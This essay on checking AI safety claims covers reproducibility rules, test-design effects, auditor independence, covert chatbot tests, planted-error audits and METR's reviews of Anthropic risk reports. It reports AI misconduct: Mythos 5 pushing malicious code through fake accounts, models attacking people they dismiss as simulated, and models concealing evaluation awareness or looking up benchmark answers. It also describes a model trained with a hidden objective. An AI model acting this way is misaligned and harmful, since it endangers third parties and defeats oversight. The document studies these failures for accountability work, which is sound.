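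These gaps are weak evidence of misreporting. Reuel and colleagues apply one threshold to every test and don't allow for chance. If a model's true score on a 200-question test is 80 percent, two measurements made honestly will differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time. Because so few settings are on record, readers also can't tell which of the larger gaps come from different set-ups.

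*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard form for reporting results and fills it in for several models from public information. The form for OLMo 2, an open model, has one safety score, 80.6, with no indication of what the number measures. The safety section for Qwen3-4B-Base is empty. The paper also proposes that developers publish a procedure for challenging a score, with a deadline for the reply, so that an outsider who measured a different figure would know where to send it.

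### A proposal to make safety claims reproducible

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that a leading machine-learning conference should require this information. They say the field asks for the least evidence for the most consequential claims. Researchers commonly publish the code and data behind an ordinary benchmark score, while a claim that a powerful model is safe to release may rest on a summary figure or a paragraph of prose.

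The proposed rule would apply when a paper argues that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected, but not when it only reports a score. The paper would list each safety claim and state the model version tested, the test environment, the safeguards and graders used, and the remaining uncertainty. The researchers would choose how much to disclose, and that choice would limit what they could conclude.

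| Disclosure | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, code, grading rules and model version, enough to run the test again | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | The full material with a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary with the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | A description of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, and no conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

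In a hypothetical submission, the authors say that a new kind of training raised the refusal rate on a public test from 71 to 94 percent, and they release everything needed to repeat the test. They send a confidential panel the 2,400 prompts behind a claim about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also mention 90 days of use without a rise in incidents, but present this only as context because they share no records of it.

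The conference would begin with a checklist in the first year, then try the confidential panel on at most five papers per cycle. In the third year, it would label each accepted paper by its level of disclosure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that some test material is too dangerous to release. They reply that a small panel can examine it in confidence, as ethics boards do with patients' records, and that authors who cannot allow even this must claim less. Others may worry that the panel would leak secrets or become too close to the companies. The proposal therefore limits membership to academics and staff of government safety institutes, who would serve fixed terms and stand aside from any case involving a collaborator from the past five years.

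A further objection is that people can learn little about real use from a laboratory test, however often they repeat it. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the uncertainty but say that others can trace it if the test conditions are stated. Critics may also predict that companies will stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that readers can learn something about a company's claim if the company refuses even confidential review, which is close to the reasoning behind unravelling.

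The remaining objection is that developers can influence governments without a conference's approval. Companies may still submit their most important papers because peer review gives the work legitimacy, but most of the safety metrics that customers and regulators read appear in system cards, which no conference reviews. A regulator or an auditor could require the same statement of test conditions for a system card. Repeating a developer's test with the developer's materials would expose a misstated score, but it would also repeat any fault in the test.

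### How the design of a test changes the score

Small differences between tests can produce large gaps between their results, even when everyone reports honestly. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had the language model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure in which it searched for a hidden target on a limited budget. The model could stop at any point and declare the quest complete, unreachable or undecided. The game ended automatically if the model succeeded, so declaring the quest complete was always false.

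On six maps where the target could be reached, the model gave a false verdict in 18 of 59 games. Bronder then added one sentence explaining how to win, and the model gave no false verdicts in 58 games. By the formula above, *z* is about 4.6, far higher than in the invented comparison, even though the model had not changed. The true figure is lower because the games on each map were not independent. The added sentence also led the model to check its progress more and to stop less often to give a verdict.

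The permitted answers also affected the results. When the model could declare a quest either complete or unreachable, but nothing else, it did so in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then allowed it to answer "incomplete" as well, and on the same four maps it declared the quest complete or unreachable in only 7 of 40 games. Someone who compared the two results without knowing about the extra option would conclude that a new version of the model was much more cautious.

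Repeated runs with nothing changed gave unstable results on three of four maps. The recording software also made mistakes. In one game, it logged the model's statement "But I do not halt yet" as a decision to stop and claim success. Bronder tested one combination of models in one artificial world and does not claim that the effects would be as large elsewhere. Still, the measured effects are large enough that an outside tester should rule out such differences before accusing a developer of anything.

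Access to tools can have a similar effect. The US standards agency NIST describes how the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced the models' performance by about 15 percent. A developer that left the site available would therefore get a higher score than an outsider who tested the same model with the site blocked.

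### Different versions of one model

Models trained with the same procedure can still behave differently. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve arithmetic puzzles, and repeated the training 20 times. Across these runs, the model solved 34 to 49 percent of the puzzles and admitted 26 to 90 percent of its failures.

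Tiny changes caused such differences. Feng and colleagues kept the same random seed and data and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects the rounding of numbers. Across six ways of dividing the batches, the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 percent. They also restarted training from a saved halfway point with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten restarts produced rates from 11 to 88 percent, although the typical spread was much smaller.

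A developer could test a near-final snapshot of a model, train it a little more, and truthfully publish a figure that no longer described the released model. The model's scores on capability tests might hardly change, so they would not show that the figure was out of date. An outsider who tested the released model would get a different result from the published one, even though the developer had misreported nothing.

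Refusal rates may be steadier than these admission rates. Feng and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so nothing in the training kept the admission rate stable. When they taught a model an explicit rule for when to use a certain polite phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed it perfectly at the end of training. Developers train their models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should steady refusal rates in a similar way. The results are more worrying for behaviour that developers test but do not train for. Most of the experiments also used models far smaller than commercial ones. In eight runs with a larger model, the admission rate ranged from 6 to 63 percent, but the share of problems solved also varied considerably.

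Developers can also choose among versions on purpose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Some companies could test many versions privately and then publish the score of one, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Part of the winning score is likely to be luck, as it is when a developer publishes the best of several runs. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, so the study is evidence about capability claims and does not show that developers select safety scores the same way.

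### When both tests share an error

Published cases of outsiders repeating a developer's own safety test with the same questions and grader are hard to find. Developers' policies do not always provide for such replication. Stelling and colleagues gave one of the frameworks they graded a score of 10 percent for outside replication of its safeguard tests, because external experts only supplemented the company's own team and the framework did not describe their methods.

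In the closest recent case for a language model, two organisations investigated the same behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. AISI recreated the situation in simulations, and Anthropic did its own analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

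More tests of the same kind would not settle that disagreement, because a model may detect an outsider's test as easily as its developer's. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time when it classifies its input as a test and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The developer and the outsider could both measure 1 percent, and readers would take the agreement as confirmation. Unannounced tests would avoid this problem only if the model failed to detect them.

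Models often seem to suspect that they are being tested. In the latest figure, from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Counting only the cases where a model voices this suspicion can miss others. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. None of these figures measures how much the suspicion changed the models' behavior.

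Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason to dismiss bad results than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A high failure rate in either the developer's or the outside test therefore deserves attention, but matching low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

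### Driverless cars and real crashes

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, and driverless cars have an unusually good one. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. In an earlier analysis of about 170 million miles, Waymo reported that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

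In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, checked the company's safety record from outside. Since 2021 US regulators have required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. Until the rule changed in 2025, it covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, do not report more than half of their crashes to the police.

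The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driver. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged that 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars met or might have met this standard. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75.

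The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents, or about 7.4 per million miles. A careless comparison with the human rate would put Waymo's 83 percent higher. If the researchers had counted only the 25 crashes they were confident someone would report, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent lower than the human rate. Police involvement gave them a partial check on their coding, since police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable and 16 percent of the others.

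The comparison also depends on the human baseline. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where people had about half as many reported crashes per mile as in Phoenix. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on only two crashes. The overall human rate gives the most weight to places where people drive the most, which may not be where Waymo drives the most. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate to about 3.8 and the reduction to 67 percent, a small change in this case.

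Waymo said that the IIHS study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2026). The IIHS team found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 percent Waymo had reported, but the underlying crash rates for human drivers seem quite different. In September Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes. If the reduction was still about 82 percent over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. This may be partly because earlier Waymo research added an estimate of unreported crashes. Because the two methods produced nearly the same reduction from such different baselines, their agreement is better evidence than a repetition of one method would have been.

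The check relied on Waymo for the mileage, but only a very large error in that figure would change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 percent, its crash rate would still be 65 percent below the human one. For the two rates to be equal, Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than threefold. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

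The injury figures need more caution because about half of the driverless Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Deaths are too rare to judge even from this much driving. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or roughly one per 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

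Researchers have also compared insurance claims. The injured party makes the claim and the insurer has money at stake, so the record depends less on the car company's own account. Teoh and colleagues note that claims data are harder to obtain than police reports and may cover only certain places and periods. They found their own results consistent with the claims study and with studies that used cameras and sensors to record how people drive.

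### Why chatbots and agents have no such record

A harmful answer from a chatbot rarely leaves a record like a police report. The person who received it may have wanted it, and any injury may happen months later and somewhere else, so people may not connect the injury to the answer. Traffic police and insurers recorded crashes before driverless cars existed, but no comparable institution records the effects of bad advice. The new state AI laws require reports only of critical safety incidents and keep those reports confidential.

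Researchers would also need to know how much people use each model for the purpose in question. A hundred harmful answers to 10,000 dangerous requests is a far higher rate than a hundred to 10 million, but developers do not routinely publish such counts. A human baseline is also hard to define. Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with people driving the same streets, but no group of people answers strangers' questions on the scale that chatbots do. Comparing one model with another would avoid the need for a human baseline, if both had similar users.

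AI developers also replace their models quickly. The IIHS study used four years of crashes, while Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 within a few months. Waymo updates its software too, but it keeps reporting on the same basic task. A new AI model may attract different users and take on different work, so old incidents are weaker evidence about it.

Agents would be easier to study than chatbots because an agent that deletes the wrong files or makes an unauthorised payment leaves a log, and the owner is likely to notice. Developers could report how many tasks their agents had attempted and how many had caused a loss above some fixed amount. Every company would have to define such losses in the same way, or researchers would have to sort minor mishaps from serious ones by hand, as the IIHS team did. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent causes such losses in fewer than one in 100,000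 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without a loss. A popular agent could complete that many quickly, but the result would mean little unless someone reliably recorded the losses.

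## Experiments on reporters, readers and auditors

An experimenter can decide at random which auditor checks a report and whether a reader sees a result or a blank. In a laboratory, the experimenter also knows the true figure and can count false reports directly. Most of the experiments below concern company accounts, suppliers or pollution, so applying them to AI is still a proposal.

### What readers make of silence

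In the theory of unravelling, readers assume the worst of a missing result, and reporters who foresee this hide almost nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game between a sender and a receiver. In such games, the sender sees a number and can show it at no cost or stay silent, but cannot show a false one. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when their guesses are accurate and senders when the guesses are high, much as a developer gains when customers think well of its model.

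The senders instead showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond. They expected receivers to overestimate the withheld numbers, and on average they were right. Many receivers' guesses were too high, but consistent with their stated beliefs, so the error came from what they believed about silent senders rather than from careless guessing.

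This excessive trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who guesses 3 and then learns that the hidden number was 1 can work out after a few rounds what silence usually means. So unravelling can still happen, but readers may first have to learn the scepticism that the theory assumes they already have.

Partial learning would help too. In the earlier example, half of readers took silence to mean an average score, and the bottom third of developers hid their results. By the same calculation, if a share *s* of readers are that trusting, the bottom *s*/(1 + *s*) of developers hide their results. That is the bottom sixth if a fifth of readers are too trusting, and only about the bottom 5 percent if one reader in twenty is.

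Readers of system cards get little feedback of this kind, because a customer who finds a test score missing seldom learns it later. Outside testers could provide some by running the tests that developers leave out and publishing the results. An experimenter could first check whether this would work. Purchasing managers would read ten system cards, each with one score missing, and guess the missing scores. Half, chosen at random, would learn the true score after each guess. If they became more sceptical than the others, and remained so when reading a new developer's card, the feedback would be worth providing.

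The experimenter would also have to tell the managers how often developers had run the missing test. In the earlier example in which three quarters of developers have a result, the average score of silent developers is 1/3, so a guess of 1/3 would be right and only a manager who guessed higher would be too trusting.

### Who chooses the auditor

An audit could spare readers some of this guesswork, provided the auditor reports what it finds. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets that differed in who could hire and fire the auditor. When they moved this power from managers to investors, the proportion of independence violations fell significantly. They could measure violations directly, which is very difficult in real audits because researchers rarely know what the auditor privately concluded. Their analysis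 also suggests that fewer violations increased the market's total gains.

The people who rely on AI safety claims are too scattered to hire an auditor themselves, so someone would have to do it for them. In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019) tested a similar arrangement. They compared markets where the manager hired the auditor with markets where an independent third party did and the experimenters told auditors that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality was significantly higher with the third party, even though it chose auditors at random and so did not reward good work. Quality rose further when the third party took auditors' accuracy into account. A state agency that assigned auditors to AI developers could therefore start by choosing them at random and later favour those whose audits had proved accurate, if it could find out which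 had.

Professional auditors seem to respond similarly. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in China that varied whether a regulator designated the auditor and the risk of a lawsuit. Designation improved independence, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each of the four conditions had only about 20 auditors.

These experiments don't show whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays. Pensamiento and Valdés separate the two in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*. A social audit checks whether a supplier meets standards of social responsibility. In one version of their experiment the supplier neither chose nor paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did both. According to the online appendix, they made the source of the money obvious by having the supplier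 click a button to pay while the auditor looked at a screen announcing the payment.

Auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, but not when it had only paid them. The chosen auditors were especially lenient when the evidence pointed to poor practices. They were no more likely than others to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they apparently had not convinced themselves that it did. Pensamiento and Valdés think they were returning a favour. If so, training auditors to weigh evidence more objectively would do little to make them less lenient, because they already read the evidence correctly but reported something else.

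Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors. Taking away the choice could, on this evidence, remove much of the auditors' leniency, even if developers still paid them. But the experiment may understate the pressure that comes with payment. Its firms had to pay, whereas a real client can negotiate the fee or offer the prospect of other work, and an auditor with a large client has far more to lose than a participant in a laboratory.

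### How far to trust an audited figure

People say they want independent checks on AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies or direct testing by the government. It also cites research from several industries that found organisations' claims seemed more credible when audited than when self-reported. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. One interviewee wanted a central scheme to stop everybody inventing their own label.

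Greater credibility is useful only if the audited figures deserve it, since an auditor's approval can also make a false figure more convincing. Suppose 20 percent of published safety figures are false, and an auditor approves every true figure but catches 60 percent of the false ones. After approval, the chance that a figure is false is

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.09.

After the auditor approves a figure, a reader should put the chance that it is false at 9 percent, down from 20 percent. If the auditor catches only 10 percent of false figures, approval should hardly reassure readers, because 18 percent of approved figures are still false.

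An experimenter could show two groups of customers the same audited system card, tell one group that the auditor catches 60 percent of errors and the other that the auditor catches 10 percent, and ask both how likely a figure in the card is to be false. If both groups answered 2 percent, they would be trusting the word "audited" without considering how many errors the auditor catches.

Marshall (2015) studied a similar question in a market where an asset's auditor could be independent or not, and expert or average. Sellers drastically overvalued independence and expertise at first, then lowered their valuations after feedback. Buyers' valuations stayed close to the audit's expected value. If the AI market behaves the same way, developers may at first pay too much for a distinguished auditor's name. The buyers' accuracy may not carry over to customers who read a system card, because the experiment's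 simplified market let buyers learn what an audit was worth, whereas those customers would seldom know the auditor's detection rate.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an auditing reform on real auditors over two years. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed a false report.

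But the factories chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. Under the reform, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half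 of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. For example, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeated readings.

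| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in the same range, as the colleges measured them | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

A cluster of results just below a limit can occur without false reporting, because factories may spend only enough on filters to comply. Here the colleges' tests showed no such cluster, so the auditors must have invented it. An outsider who saw a similar cluster in published safety scores would need repeated tests to draw the same conclusion.

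The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from a change in how auditors behaved, and not just from the reform attracting better auditors.

The factories in the reformed group then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again, including at factories that had never filed a report. The average reading there was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1 percent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due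 to chance.

The dirtiest factories cut pollution the most, probably because they were the most likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time when the excess was under 50 percent. So accurate reports reduced pollution where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty.

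Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group but did not jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not assigned them at random. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that over a longer period, the people who repeat the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

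### An AI version, and whether it could work

An AI version could use published safety metrics in place of factories. An agency would choose half of the metrics by lottery, assign each an auditor at random, and pay the auditor a fixed fee from a fund that all developers pay into. The auditor would rerun the test on the stated version of the model and report its own figure. A second laboratory would repeat a fifth of these audits without warning, and auditors whose figures matched the laboratory's would earn more. For the other half, developers would hire their own auditors, as Illinois will allow, and the second laboratory would check a sample of those audits at the end. The main outcome would be how often auditors confirmed a figure that the second laboratory found to be wrong by more than an agreed margin.

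Repeating a measurement would be easier with an AI model than with the factories in Gujarat, where pollution changed from day to day and two honest readings could differ. A saved version of a model doesn't change, and the second laboratory can reduce chance variation by running the test more times.

If the reform worked as well as it did in Gujarat and cut false confirmations from 29 to 5 percent, the experiment would need about 75 metrics to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A few developers could supply that many. If the reform cut false confirmations only from 10 to 5 percent, the experiment would need about 870 metrics for the same chance.

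Both numbers depend on the results being independent, which is doubtful when a developer has metrics in both groups. The same staff would prepare all the metrics, and might take more care with all of them once they expected random checks. There were tentative signs of this in Gujarat, where auditors seemed to become more accurate at factories under the old system after one of their other audits had been checked. Such a spillover would make a successful reform look less effective than it was.

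The agency could avoid this by assigning whole developers to one system or the other, but there are too few of them. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six developers come under the reform. Even if the reform had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three developers under it did better than the other three. With eight developers the chance would be 1 in 70, but the experiment could still detect only a very large and consistent effect.

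Too few auditors would be another problem. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit an advanced AI model, each would have a one in three chance of drawing the same developer again the next year. That would give the firm some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, especially if it could sell the developer other services in the meantime. An agency could forbid those sales, or hire individual testers from many organisations instead of whole firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors probably would. They also point out that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but doubt that this is enough without a regulator.

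Researchers could avoid most of these shortages by running a pilot with the many smaller developers that release their models for anyone to download. They could let half of the developers choose an auditor from a list, assign auditors to the rest, and rerun every test themselves. This would show whether AI auditors are more lenient when developers choose them, although small developers can offer auditors less future business than large ones can.

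Better audits might not make models safer unless customers or regulators react to the scores. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a factory for polluting, whereas the three American state laws punish false statements about catastrophic risk and broken promises, but not poor scores.

### Unannounced tests

Gujarat's factories knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could burn less fuel or run their filters harder that day. The repeat visits came without warning. An outsider can also test a chatbot without warning the company, by using an ordinary account. This kind of field audit examines the product that customers use, including its safeguards and system prompt.

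CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planned violence. Eight of the ten would help. Across all responses, the chatbots gave usable assistance about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

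In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four widely used AI platforms and obtained information from each that could help someone carry out an attack, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence*.

A few tests like these can prove that a safeguard fails, but not how often. Testers usually choose requests they expect to be revealing, so a 75 percent failure rate applies to those requests, not to all the dangerous requests people make. Some testers also keep trying until a product fails. If a model fails 1 percent of the time, a tester who makes up to 200 independent attempts has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the tester reports only that the model failed, readers can't distinguish it from a model that fails every time. A clean result from a few tests is just as hard to interpret, because a model that passed 18 independent tests could,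 at 95 percent confidence, still fail on up to 15 percent of similar requests.

Claude's 76 percent is the share of responses that discouraged violence. It is not comparable with Anthropic's harmless response rate, because a response can refuse to help without trying to discourage violence.

To estimate a failure rate, testers would first define a set of requests, draw a random sample from it and fix the number of attempts. They could also vary one feature of the account at random, as researchers studying hiring discrimination do when they send employers matching applications under different names. All the accounts in the CNN test posed as young boys, so the results don't show whether the chatbots treated them differently from adults. The testers could have found out by giving half of the accounts an adult's age.

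A similar comparison could show whether a developer's product behaves differently when the developer knows about a test. Testers would send the same requests to the same version through ordinary accounts and through accounts disclosed to the developer. Distinguishing a failure rate of 3 percent from one of 1 percent would take about 770 requests through each set of accounts. The same result from both sets would be evidence against special treatment by the developer. It would not rule out evaluation awareness, because the model might recognise the requests themselves as a test.

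### Planting errors for auditors to find

Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know how many errors the auditor misses, but in ordinary work nobody can count them. In a planted-error trial, the organisers add known faults to a set of records before the auditor sees them, then use the share the auditor finds to estimate the detection rate. They should work on a confidential copy of the records so that no false figure reaches the public.

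Each of the four ways in which a safety figure can mislead calls for a different fault:

| Way of misleading | Fault to plant | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | Raise a score in the draft system card from 94 to 97 percent | Recount the graded answers |
| Selective disclosure | Remove the three worst runs from the test records | Compare the records with the computer logs |
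| Test misses the property it names | Make the grader pass every answer above a certain length | Regrade a sample by hand |
| Tested and released versions differ | Substitute transcripts from an earlier version | Rerun some prompts on the released version |

Suppose an auditor finds 18 of 30 planted faults. The detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 75 percent. If the auditor also finds six genuine errors, the best estimate is that the records contained 6/0.6 = 10, of which four remain undetected. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A clumsy forgery may be easier to spot than an honest mistake in a grading program, in which case more than four genuine errors would remain.

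The organisers should report the detection rate separately for each kind of fault, because an auditor who recounts answers very well might never notice a missing run. They should also include records without faults, to measure how often auditors object to correct figures. If only 5 of 100 published figures are false, an auditor who detects 60 percent of false figures but objects to 20 percent of correct ones will raise 22 objections, and only 3 of them will be right.

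Auditors who know they are in an experiment may look harder than usual. Airport security agencies deal with this problem by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see during normal shifts. An agency that assigned auditors to AI developers could occasionally add an altered file to their routine work, with their general consent but no warning about the particular file.

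Researchers could also use the measured rate to calculate how large a penalty has to be. In the earlier example of a $100 million lie, if a trial showed that the auditor recognised 60 percent of the false figures it checked instead of 90 percent, the further loss needed to deter the lie would rise from $456 million to $733 million.

Anthropic ran the closest AI equivalent in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but because only one team had limited access, the difference could also reflect skill or luck.

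The teams had to find a fault planted in the model's behaviour, which is harder than checking a published score against records. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. All four examined the same model, so the exercise could not show how often investigators would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. Repeating it with 20 or 30 models, some of them unaltered, would measure false alarms as well as detection. Assigning the level of access at random would show how much of the difference between teams was due to access.

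## Reviews by outsiders admitted to internal records

The evaluation group METR has read internal records behind several of Anthropic's risk reports and published its conclusions. These reviews are like case reports in medicine, which describe single patients. Even one can prove that a certain kind of error happens, but they can't show how common the error is, because there are only a handful, all by one group and mostly of one company that volunteered.

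### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft internal review, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but completed only one interview before publication, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

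METR learned more from its written follow-up questions. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because penalising what a model writes may teach it to hide its reasons instead of changing its behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted the checklist without further questions would have missed it. METR eventually agreed that the risk was low, although it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. The number of significant issues fell from six to three between METR's drafts, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

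METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

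Two of the published results in that report gave an incomplete picture. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its system card shows that three of them had first called this likely and two had called it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic also told METR privately that its test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. The published score therefore probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

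Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of the review. METR (2026) reviewed the new version separately and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends that people read the review of the original version. Other reviewers should copy this practice, because a verdict on the corrected version alone would not show how many errors the original contained.

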